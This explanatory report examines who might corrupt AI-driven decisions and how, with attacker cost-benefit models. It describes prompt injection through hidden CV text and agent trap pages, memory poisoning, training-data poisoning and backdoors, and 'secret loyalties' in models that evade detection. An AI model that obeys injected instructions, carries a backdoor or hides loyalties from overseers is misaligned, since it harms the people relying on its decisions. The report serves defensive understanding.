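# Who would gain from corrupting AI-driven decisions, and what they can do

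## What it means to corrupt an AI-driven decision

An AI-driven decision is a choice made by an AI system, or by a person relying mainly on the system's output. For example, a shopper buys the kettle an assistant recommends, a recruiter interviews the candidates a model ranked highest, an advertising platform rejects an advertisement because a classifier flagged it, or an analyst briefs a minister from an AI-written summary. Corrupting such a decision means secretly changing the AI system's input, its stored memory or what it learned in training, so that its output serves the attacker.

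Security specialists treat corrupted decisions as a problem of integrity. They traditionally divide security into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic) and availability (systems keep running). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity has received the least attention of the three in AI. Outages immediately cost companies revenue, so companies protect availability for commercial reasons. Researchers, notably at the US research institute RAND, have worked on confidentiality because of the risk that models will be stolen. A corrupted decision causes no outage and may look exactly like a sound one.

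Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe the traditional aims of a cyber attacker as getting in, gaining privileges, moving through the network and taking data out. When an organisation acts on an AI system's output, an attacker can instead aim to corrupt that output, sometimes without breaking in.

### One purchase, from training data to payment

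An imaginary hospital uses an AI agent to reorder surgical gloves. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as browsing, sending messages or paying. Staff give it a quantity, a budget and a delivery date. The agent finds suppliers, compares them, picks one and pays. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues most of the weak points in this process.

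The path starts long before the order, when a developer trains the language model inside the agent. The developer first trains it on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web, and then adjusts it with smaller sets of model answers and human ratings. Outsiders can tamper with the web text. Some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can change the content at those addresses. The attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect on the model, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". The later, smaller datasets are mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to get at them. However, a developer who trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, for example, lets anyone with an account contribute a little.

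Then a vendor builds the model into a purchasing product. The vendor may well have taken the model from a third party, and attackers can offer doctored models for download. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden behaviour survived further training by the downstream user. The vendor also writes the standing instructions, for example that the agent must stay within budget.

When the glove order arrives, the agent starts fetching supplier pages, catalogue entries and reviews. Fetching documents while preparing an answer is called retrieval. An outsider who controls one page that the agent will fetch can put text in front of the model without any contact with the model or its developer. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the supplier's page as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the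 UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nothing in its construction separates instructions the model may follow from text it should only consult.

An attacker can also corrupt an agent's later decisions through its memory. An agent uses the result of each step as input for the next, and some agents also keep notes between tasks. If a forged message leads an agent to note that a supplier has changed its bank account, that note could misdirect the payment for every later order from that supplier, even after someone has deleted the message.

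The last steps are the choice and the payment. The agent turns its conclusion into a command to the hospital's payment system, and if that command runs without a human check, whatever went wrong earlier now costs money. According to David C, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Human approval helps less than one might hope, because the approver probably sees a supplier's name and a short justification, and never opens the page they came from. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, distinguishes such manipulation from propaganda on the grounds that only the machine has to process the manipulated material, whereas a propagandist has to reach people and persuade them.

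### Prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its user's instructions. David C's example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides from human readers a line of text in his CV that tells the system to approve him for interview. If the model follows this instruction, the recruiter sees a good score and has no reason to look further.

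David C's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely fixed that problem by giving data and commands separate channels. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, and advises designers to limit what a confused system can do. Some proposed defences, such as marking outside text as data, do make attacks less likely to succeed. He claims that a risk will remain, not that every attempt works.

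Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The simplest version Smith and Ingram describe is label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels on some training examples. For example, if an attacker marks fraudulent invoices as genuine, a filter trained on those labels lets similar invoices through.

Hershkovitz uses the term to include tampering with the sources a system consults when it answers, while Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for interference with training data. The narrower sense is more useful because the two kinds of interference behave differently. A planted web page works as long as it stays online and the system keeps fetching it. Whatever a model learns from corrupted training data stays in the model until its developer retrains or replaces it, but the attacker may have to wait months for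 a training run to find out whether the interference worked.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 demonstration in which an image model mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carried a yellow square. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering directly with the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For the hospital, the signal might be an odd phrase in one supplier's product description. The agent would choose well in every test the hospital ran without that phrase. Vassilev and colleagues add that the signal has to be rare in ordinary use, since otherwise people would notice the behaviour.

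### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a system work worse, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else. A sabotaged purchasing agent overpays, misses delivery dates or takes far too long to answer, while a subverted one does its job competently but steers a tenth of the orders to one firm. Ordinary performance monitoring tends to reveal sabotage. Subversion can leave average performance almost unchanged, which is much of its appeal to anyone who wants to keep profiting from it.

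A general slant, such as favouring one government's views on every subject, is a crude form of subversion, and evaluators can find it by asking enough questions on sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a signal activates it. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call secret loyalties, where a model works towards an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a signal, and adapts to avoid detection. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for this, but expected that they might soon acquire both.

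Their terms apply to models, but an attacker can corrupt a decision in the same two ways while leaving the model intact. The candidate with the hidden line subverted a hiring decision this way. Sabotage can also serve an attacker who wants more than damage. Smith and Ingram list flooding a system with false positives among attackers' aims. If a fraud filter raises alarms all day, tired staff may start approving flagged transactions without checking them, which helps a fraudster as much as a backdoor would.

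### Misuse and honest mistakes

In a corrupted decision, as the term is used here, the person or organisation relying on the AI system is deceived. A fraudster who has a chatbot draft his phishing emails has not corrupted it, because the chatbot does what he asks and the victims are the people who open the emails. Sometimes he must first get round the developer's restrictions, which Vassilev and colleagues categorise separately as misuse enablement. The techniques for misusing and corrupting AI systems overlap, and one person can do both at once, for instance by using a language model to write hundreds of web pages meant to sway other people's shopping assistants.

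AI systems also make bad choices when nobody is attacking them, so *Adversarial Machine Learning* leaves failures such as plain inaccuracy out of its scope. These errors can be large. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents buy from businesses, every model tested leaned heavily towards the first offer it received. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time under some conditions. GPT-4.1, the least extreme case, still took the first offer 60% of the time when choosing a contractor, against 13.3% for the third. A supplier with a mediocre product would do well in that market just by replying quickly, without attacking anything. These were 2025 models in a simulation, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or real shops.

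In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that varying products' attributes and adding persuasive cues shifted agents' choices substantially and predictably.

Because AI agents' biases are predictable, it is hard to say where corruption begins. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that AI agents show their biases uniformly, so sellers can exploit them without knowing how the agents work or intending harm. A seller who tries several descriptions and keeps the one that sells may exploit a weakness in the model without knowing it exists. In the *Toolflation* (2026) experiment, the sellers were themselves AI agents, which rewrote descriptions of software tools round after round. Other agents chose among the tools from the descriptions alone, and the experimenters checked those choices against what the tools actually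 produced. Although their instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty, the selling agents began to use generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it, and this harmed the market.

Whether that is corruption depends on how much weight one gives to secrecy and purpose. An accurate product description that everyone can read seems no worse than a good shop window, even if it is worded to make an AI system more likely to choose the product. Text that human visitors cannot see is closer to corruption. The hard cases lie in between, such as an exaggerated claim in plain view that the seller expects no human to read, and no definition will settle all of them.

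### Intent, capability and opportunity

None of the weak points described so far is a threat by itself. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016) treats a software bug or a weak password as a vulnerability, and whoever takes advantage of it as the threat. Analysts assess that person or group by breaking the threat into parts. A SANS Institute definition, cited by the security company Sophos, lists intent, opportunity and capability. CREST (2024), an industry body, and the UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) refer only to adversaries' intent and capability.

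Intent covers what the attacker wants and how badly, including whether the gain is worth the consequences of being caught. Capability is the skill, money and access the attacker can bring. Opportunity depends mostly on the victim: whether an AI system makes the decision at all, what it reads, and what it may do without asking. A rival glove supplier has a strong reason to want the hospital's order and can easily edit its own product page. It has an opportunity if the agent reads the open web and pays unsupervised, but almost none if the agent may buy only from five vendors under contract and the supplier isn't one of them. A foreign intelligence service could probably do far more than the supplier, but it has little apparent reason to interfere with a glove order.

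Keeping the parts separate also explains some disagreements between experts. Hershkovitz counts cybercriminals and corporate competitors among the plausible actors because the barriers to entry are low. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main suspects because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. Hershkovitz is mostly asking who could corrupt a decision, while Banerjee and Aarne are asking who would find it worth the effort. They also have different targets in mind. Banerjee and Aarne focus on tampering inside the most advanced models, which is difficult, so their reasoning is of little use for judging whether a criminal would hide one line of text in an invoice.

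Smith and Ingram warn that much academic work on attacking AI ignores operating conditions and may fail outside the laboratory. They also warn that an intruder who already has access to the surrounding computers often has easier options. A successful laboratory demonstration therefore shows that a weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can exploit it in a working system.

Opportunities to corrupt AI-driven decisions grow as organisations hand more decisions to AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. (Their summary says over 60% use it daily, which the figure doesn't support.) They also report that between August 2022 and August 2023 the number of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value from $269 million to $4.3 billion. Those numbers are three years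 old and the values are only potential, so they show the trend better than the current level. In commerce, the role of AI is also changing. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* notes that customers of the AI search company Perplexity can now buy directly through its interface, so a corrupted recommendation can lead straight to a purchase.

Some organisations do not know how exposed they are. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, drew on interviews with five clients in insurance, banking and media, some of whom were unaware that their own operations used AI. Five interviews prove little about industry at large, but they suggest why counts of AI use can miss some of it. Such counts also mix very different kinds of use. The 64% includes both a civil servant who has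 a chatbot tidy the grammar of a memo every morning and one who forwards its assessment of a contractor without reading the sources, though only the second gives an outsider a decision worth corrupting.

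## How an attacker's expected gain is worked out

A decision is worth corrupting if the attacker can expect to gain more from it than the attempt will cost him. For someone who wants money, the calculation is:

**Expected gain = (number of targets × chance of success × gain per success) − cost − (chance of being caught × penalty)**

A target here is one occasion on which an AI system processes the attacker's material, such as an agent's visit to a web page or an automated check of an invoice. The chance of success is the share of those occasions on which the system makes the decision the attacker wants. The gain per success is what the attacker keeps, which may be much less than the victim loses. Cost covers everything he spends, including his time, whether or not the attack works. The penalty is the monetary value of what he suffers if caught, from a closed account to a prison sentence.

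An attack has to make a profit and also earn more than the attacker's best alternative use of the same time and money, which may be another crime or an honest job. A supplier who expects to make $2,000 from a week of hiding text on product pages won't bother if a week of sales calls would bring in $3,000. People disagree about whether criminals would bother to corrupt AI-driven decisions, partly because ransomware already pays criminals well.

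### Where the formula comes from

The idea goes back to the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (roughly, the satisfaction it brings, averaged over the possible outcomes) is higher than he could get by using his time and resources in another way. Becker thought that some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and that their basic motivation is much the same. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as:

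EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the money equivalent of the punishment, and U converts income into satisfaction. For an offender who cares only about the average amount of money, the formula simplifies to Y − pf.

For that offender, halving the chance of conviction has the same effect as halving the punishment. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction. Becker cites estimates from US state data on seven felonies, in which it usually affected the number of offences more than the punishment did. He inferred that offenders, on balance, like risk. The data covered crimes such as burglary and car theft, so the pattern may not hold for people who plant text on web pages.

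An attacker on the internet can reach millions of people at once, unlike Becker's offender, who commits one offence at a time. Florêncio and Herley (2013) adapted Becker's calculation to such attackers in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* They wanted to explain why people came to so little harm online. Many used a pet's name as a password or left their software unpatched, yet by the estimates of the time fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

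The attacker in their model adds up what he can expect to take from everyone he attacks, allows for the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and subtracts his costs:

Expected gain = (1 − S) × (P₁G₁ + P₂G₂ + … + PₙGₙ) − C

P₁ is the probability that the first user falls for the attack and G₁ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and so on for all n users. S is the chance that the service provider steps in, and C is the cost of reaching everyone. The attacker works out the expected gain from each available attack and picks the most profitable. If every user is equally likely to fall for the attack and would yield the same gain, the long bracket reduces to the number of targets times the chance of success times the gain per success. This equation has no term for punishment, so the one in the formula at the start of this section comes from Becker.

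An attack that works easily on one person can still lose money across a population. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of a bank account whose password is the name of the owner's dog. Finding out the names of a million strangers' dogs would cost an attacker far more than the information is worth. The owner is safe despite her weak password because the attack isn't profitable on average.

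Finding the right victims is also hard. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) considers an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit, in a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. He has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Even after decades of medical effort, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. An attacker who wants to get a doctored invoice past an AI system has the same difficulty if he can't tell from outside which firms let AI approve their invoices.

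This matters less if the attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. Herley calls such attacks scalable. An attack through a web page that any agent may read is scalable, while a bid written to exploit one ministry's procurement system is not. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley adds that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims of above-average value, and needs that value to be visible and concentrated in a few people.

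### A trap page with invented numbers

Suppose a fraudster puts up a web page that tells AI agents to pay a $3 licence fee for something worthless. The numbers are invented, but SC Media has reported on real trap pages that probably aimed for payments of $1 to $5. The page gets 100,000 visits from agents. Only 1% of the agents can pay without asking their users, which leaves 1,000, and the page deceives 10% of those. The fraudster receives 100 payments, or $300.

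If 20% of the agents can pay, they make 20,000 of the visits. The page again deceives the agent in 10% of those visits, and the fraudster collects $6,000.

He also has costs. Say he spends $500 building the page and attracting agents to it. He has a 1% chance of being caught, and would pay $50,000 to avoid the consequences, so the expected penalty is another $500. He therefore needs to take $1,000 to break even.

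| Agents able to pay | Payments received | Takings | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $300 | −$700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |

If an attacker could make $2,000 from ordinary phishing with the same effort, the trap page is the better choice only when more than 10% of agents can pay.

The fraudster takes more in the bottom row than in the top one only because users have given more agents access to money. As people delegate more to agents, an attack that nobody bothers with can become worth copying, possibly suddenly. A year without such thefts is therefore weak evidence about the next year if users are granting more payment rights in the meantime. To bring the takings back down from $6,000 to $300 without withdrawing those rights, developers would have to cut the share of agents deceived from 10% to 0.5%.

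The example may make delegation look somewhat worse than it is, because it keeps the 10% fixed. Developers may well test an agent with a wallet harder than one that only reads. The example also has only one fraudster, while Florêncio and Herley stress that attackers compete for the same victims. Ten trap pages might have to share roughly what one would take alone, and each would have its own costs.

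The fraudster earns an average of 6 cents per visit at the higher rate and 0.3 cents at the lower rate. Even 6 cents is too little to justify spending a minute studying each agent, so the fraud works only if he automates it.

### What makes a decision more attractive to attack

Any change that raises one of the gains in the formula, or lowers a cost or the expected penalty, strengthens the incentive.

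An attacker who controls a decision still needs a quick way to turn it into money. Herley argues that online criminals often get access fairly easily and then struggle to make money from it. Stolen bank passwords reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief therefore needs a "money mule", who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. An AI agent that sends irreversible payments directly to the attacker removes the need for a mule. Corrupting an analyst's briefing earns money only if somebody acts on it in a way the attacker can profit from.

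Stock trading falls in between. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) fed fabricated news to AI trading agents in a replay of two months of real share prices. Each agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A false news item could make an agent place an order of about $16,000 in the direction the attacker chose. However, Wang and Saxena estimate that the price change from one such order would be worth only $5 to $20 to the attacker, and probably less for the fairly large companies in their test. The attacker would need capital and a brokerage account to collect that money, so someone who can only post on social media could control the trade but earn nothing from it.

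An attacker can gain more by corrupting **a model or source that serves many users**. The same post can reach every agent that reads the feed, so an extra victim costs the attacker nothing. A post that misled 10,000 agents would be worth about $100,000 to someone with the capital to exploit it, based on Wang and Saxena's rough figure of $10 per agent. The $10 is a theoretical estimate because their test replayed old prices, which trades couldn't move. Corrupting a widely used model could have even greater reach. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a future in which a handful of AI coding agents write nearly all new American software, and Chinese intelligence corrupts one of them instead of breaking into thousands of separate codebases.

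Reaching so many victims also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Herley points out that scalable attacks are hard to hide and that they attract defenders as well as rival attackers. A developer who notices the attack may be able to protect every customer with a single update, so the attacker might earn a lot for a few days and then nothing.

In April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that S&P 500 companies lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Human traders had those three minutes to doubt the news, but an agent that trades without a human check could place its order before anyone had read it.

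In Florêncio and Herley's equation, an outside check reduces the attacker's total takings by the share of frauds it catches. If a bank catches nine frauds in ten, he keeps a tenth of what he would otherwise have made, however many people he deceives. Approval by a manager who sees only the agent's own summary gives much less protection.

An attacker who manipulates an AI's decision can deny wrongdoing more easily than a fraudster who empties a bank account. For example, a supplier whose web page won over a purchasing agent can claim that he was only trying to describe his product well, and perhaps the agent would have chosen him anyway. Because AI systems also make odd choices when nobody is attacking them, many victims will never suspect an attack, and the rest may struggle to prove it.

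Deniability lowers both the chance of being caught and the likely penalty. The law can be unclear even when the culprit is known. Banerjee and Aarne expect that US prosecutors would often use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against an employee who corrupts a model. But as far as they know, no one has tested that law against a person who used only the access their job gave them. If Becker was right that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, longer sentences would only partly make up for poor detection.

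### How the formula changes for a state

A state weighs similar things, but it mostly isn't after money. It may want a rival's analysts to underestimate its army, or a rival's drones not to fire. It may also care about a single target, and if that target is important enough, it can accept a low chance of success and a high cost per attempt.

States have more money than criminals, but some of their tools are scarce. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of zero-days, which are flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about. An intelligence service has a limited number of them and may not want to use one on a minor target. Corrupting an AI system therefore often has to be worth more to the service than any other operation that could use the same zero-day.

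The penalty is also different for a state. A court can rarely punish a foreign government, but the victim can expel diplomats, impose sanctions or retaliate in kind. These responses depend on establishing who carried out the attack (attribution), so a state that can plausibly deny responsibility has less to fear. The penalty may also shrink as relations worsen, since a government already at war with its target has little goodwill left to lose.

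States may also value access they never use. A backdoor in a rival's military system is a bit like an insurance policy, which can be worth buying even if the holder never makes a claim. For access of this kind, the formula becomes:

**Expected strategic gain = (chance that the state needs the access × chance that it still works × value of using it) − cost − (chance of attribution × cost of retaliation)**

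Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intelligence service could hide a backdoor in the model that guides a rival's drones. It estimates a 5% chance of war while the model is in service and a 50% chance that the backdoor would still work by then. Being able to disable the drones in a war would be worth the equivalent of $2 billion, so the backdoor's expected value is $50 million (0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion). If the operation costs $20 million and the expected cost of retaliation is $10 million, the service's expected gain is $20 million. The service has this expected gain despite a 95% chance that it will never need the backdoor, whereas an ordinary fraudster gains from a trick only if he uses or sells it.

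Governments don't put a dollar value on disabling an enemy's drones, so the example only illustrates how rare use and high value may offset each other. Holding access for years also carries risks. The rival might discover the backdoor in peacetime and retaliate before the state has benefited from it. Or the rival's developers might replace the model with one trained on clean data, which would remove the backdoor.

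Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely actors to corrupt advanced AI models, because they have strong strategic motives, ample resources and a record of sabotaging important technology. They judged this without estimating the terms of a formula. They also thought states were unlikely to invest heavily in merely making models work worse while AI was not yet central to weapons development, but expected that this could change.

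### Unknown probabilities and other motives

Outsiders can rarely estimate the terms of the formula with confidence. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study the economics of attacks, observed that the factors behind attackers' decisions remained unclear and unquantified. Even the chance of success, which researchers can measure in tests, varies a lot with the setting. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested prompt injections meant to extract a profit from customer-service agents. About 56% of attempts succeeded in airline support, the most vulnerable service tested, and some services had success rates several times higher than others. An attacker's chances against a particular company's agent could easily fall outside the range found in these tests, since the company may use another model or add its own checks.

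Errors in the terms also multiply. In the trap-page example, if the share of agents able to pay is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and the share deceived is between 1% and 50%, the takings could be anywhere from $30 to $30,000. That range is too wide to predict whether a given fraudster will put up the page, so the formula is more useful for judging the effect of a change. For example, giving more agents access to money raises the expected takings at any success rate above zero, provided that rate doesn't fall at the same time.

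Attackers don't know these probabilities in advance either, so they often have to try an attack to find out whether it pays. Florêncio and Herley expect attackers to repeat and copy profitable attacks and abandon unprofitable ones. A new attack therefore shows only that somebody thought it might be worth trying. If it is common a year later, it probably makes money for someone.

The formula also works badly for attackers who aren't seeking profit. Florêncio and Herley exclude those motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, along with "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced intruders, many of whom work for states. Becker's version can in principle include such motives, because he defines income as "monetary plus psychic", so the pleasure of revenge counts as a gain. But nobody can observe that pleasure directly. An analyst who infers it from the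 attack itself can make the formula fit any attack that has already happened, but can't use it to predict one.

Someone with a grudge also chooses victims differently. A fraudster will move on to another hospital if the first one's purchasing agent is hard to deceive, but a sacked engineer who hates the first hospital won't. Florêncio and Herley show that an attacker fixed on one victim looks for the method with the best chance of success against that victim for its cost. He may therefore exploit a weakness that would never be profitable across a large population, so the hospital can't rely on being an unattractive target.

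Banerjee and Aarne consider it moderately likely that insiders, including employees with a grievance or an ideological cause, will tamper with AI models. Insiders can do this with little effort or money because they already have access and know where monitoring is weak. The threat of prosecution deters some of them, but may do little to deter someone who is willing to go to prison for a cause or wants the public to know what they did.

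## What access, skill and money each route of attack requires

The access, skill and money an attack requires, and its chance of working, depend largely on where the attacker interferes. Anyone can put up a web page for an AI agent to read, but to change the numbers inside a commercial model, an attacker has to get into the computers of the company that runs it. This section describes six routes that cover most of the range between those extremes, ordered roughly from the cheapest to the hardest.

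### Publishing text that a system retrieves

For the cheapest route, the attacker needs only a page that the AI system will fetch. A domain name and hosting for his own page cost perhaps a few tens of dollars a year, and posting a review or forum comment on somebody else's site is free. If he can write a plausible paragraph, he has most of the skill he needs. It is harder to get the system to fetch his page instead of thousands of others on the same subject. A stranger may spend weeks trying to rank well in search results, which a supplier can skip if the hospital's agent already reads its catalogue entry.

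An attacker might save effort by buying a lapsed domain name, which comes with the reputation and incoming links it had under its previous owner. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that attackers already did this routinely for other purposes, such as spreading malware. Editing a well-kept site such as Wikipedia is less useful. Volunteers there revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so only a system that fetches the article before then would read the planted text.

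The attacker's main advantage on this route is that he can test the attack in advance. He can open an account with the same shopping assistant, ask what his victims would ask, and revise his page until the answers change. Each attempt takes minutes. He still can't be sure that a victim's system will behave like the one he tested, because success rates vary widely between settings.

Victims rarely open the pages their assistants have read, so the attack may go unnoticed for a long time. But once somebody suspects a page, an investigator can usually find the text there, at an address that somebody registered.

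### Writing to an assistant's memory

An outsider usually can't write to an assistant's saved notes directly, so he has to get the assistant to do it by placing an instruction in an email, document or web page that it reads while it can save notes. This takes about as much money and skill as any other prompt injection, but it works only if the assistant saves the planted note and then acts on it when a relevant task comes up.

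If both happen, the attack keeps working without further effort. Suppose the hospital orders gloves every month, and text on a supplier's page deceives its agent one time in ten. If the agent reads the page before every order, the supplier wins an average of 1.2 extra orders a year. If the text instead has a one-in-ten chance of planting a lasting note before the first order, the average is the same, but the supplier needs only one visit from the agent and can delete the text the next day.

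The attacker can rehearse on his own account, but he can't check whether the hospital's assistant has saved the note, and he has to succeed separately with every victim. A developer can also make this route much harder by having the assistant ask its user before it saves anything from an outside source. If the product has a list of saved notes, anyone who opens it can easily read a planted note, though the note may not record which message it came from.

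### Poisoning public training data

An attacker who wants to change what a model learns must first get material into its training data. One way is to buy lapsed domains that still appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated what this would have cost for ten large image datasets, most of which paired pictures with captions.

In May and August 2022 the researchers looked up every domain on the lists from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough domains to control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M.

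Earlier experiments had planted errors or backdoors in models by corrupting 0.01% of the data, and sometimes as little as 0.001%. The comparison slightly overstates what the buyer of a lapsed domain can do, because the attacker in the experiment behind the 0.01% figure could change both captions and pictures, while the buyer controls only the pictures.

Carlini and colleagues also examined datasets that contain copies of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's official procedure copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have edited an article shortly before it was copied. Volunteers would soon have corrected the live article, but the copy would have kept the planted text. The researchers estimated that an attacker might have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models.

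These figures are now out of date. Six of the ten image datasets adopted a check that detects swapped images, and the researchers supplied a similar fix for the most popular download tool and warned Wikipedia. In 2023 they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Banerjee and Aarne report one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories to weaken the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

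An attacker who gets material into the training data also needs the model to learn from it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this requires poisoning a fixed share of the data, as researchers used to assume. If it did, large models would be very hard to poison. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

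One hundred documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly garbled output, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

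For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The attacker in an earlier experiment was assumed to control 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plausibly publish 250 documents in a few days, but 155,000 would take a content farm or a lot of automation.

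In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The researchers had only three cases to compare, so they declined to explain why.

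A backdoor that only produces gibberish does not let an attacker steer a decision. A purchasing agent that produces gibberish whenever it meets an odd phrase is of little use to a supplier who wants the hospital's order, and the hospital would soon notice. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and they left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, needs more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive.

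Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. The number needed stayed roughly the same across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which gives that view some support. However, the best commercial models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and their developers filter the training data.

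The attacker can practise on a small model of his own, but he can't test his documents against the developer's filters, and they remain in the developer's files. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed himself. This is a limited advantage when the defender has to find 250 documents among many millions without knowing the trigger.

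### Poisoning private later-stage training data

An attacker usually has to work for the developer, or for a contractor that supplies the examples, to reach the smaller, private datasets used later in training. These datasets shape the model's final behaviour much more directly, and less training follows that might undo the attacker's work.

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage. They used examples to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless certain words followed. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger words the model behaved normally, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned version on standard tests. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public customisation service.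 Customers of that service change only their own version of the model, so the experiment is most relevant to companies that customise a model with examples from an outside supplier.

Making a model comply with forbidden requests is closer to corrupting a decision than making it produce gibberish, and a 2023 experiment by Wan and others, which Souly and colleagues cite, came closer still. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make T5, a model that is old and simple by current standards, treat chosen words or phrases as negative. A purchasing agent that used such a model to summarise customer reviews might rate every product with a particular brand name lower.

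Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders to succeed more often than people who poison the public web. An insider can study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them, and developers probably vet this data less strictly because they are thinking mostly about outsiders. The trigger often appears in plain text in the poisoned examples, where a reviewer could find it, but two recent techniques avoid this problem. In Phantom Transfer, a language model given a full description of the attack still failed to identify the poisoned examples. With inductive backdoors, the poisoned model learned both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that contained neither.

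Contractors can sometimes reach more than their employer intends. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic didn't find the flaw itself, and it stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Nobody took model weights or got into Anthropic's core network, and using a model without permission is much easier than corrupting its training.

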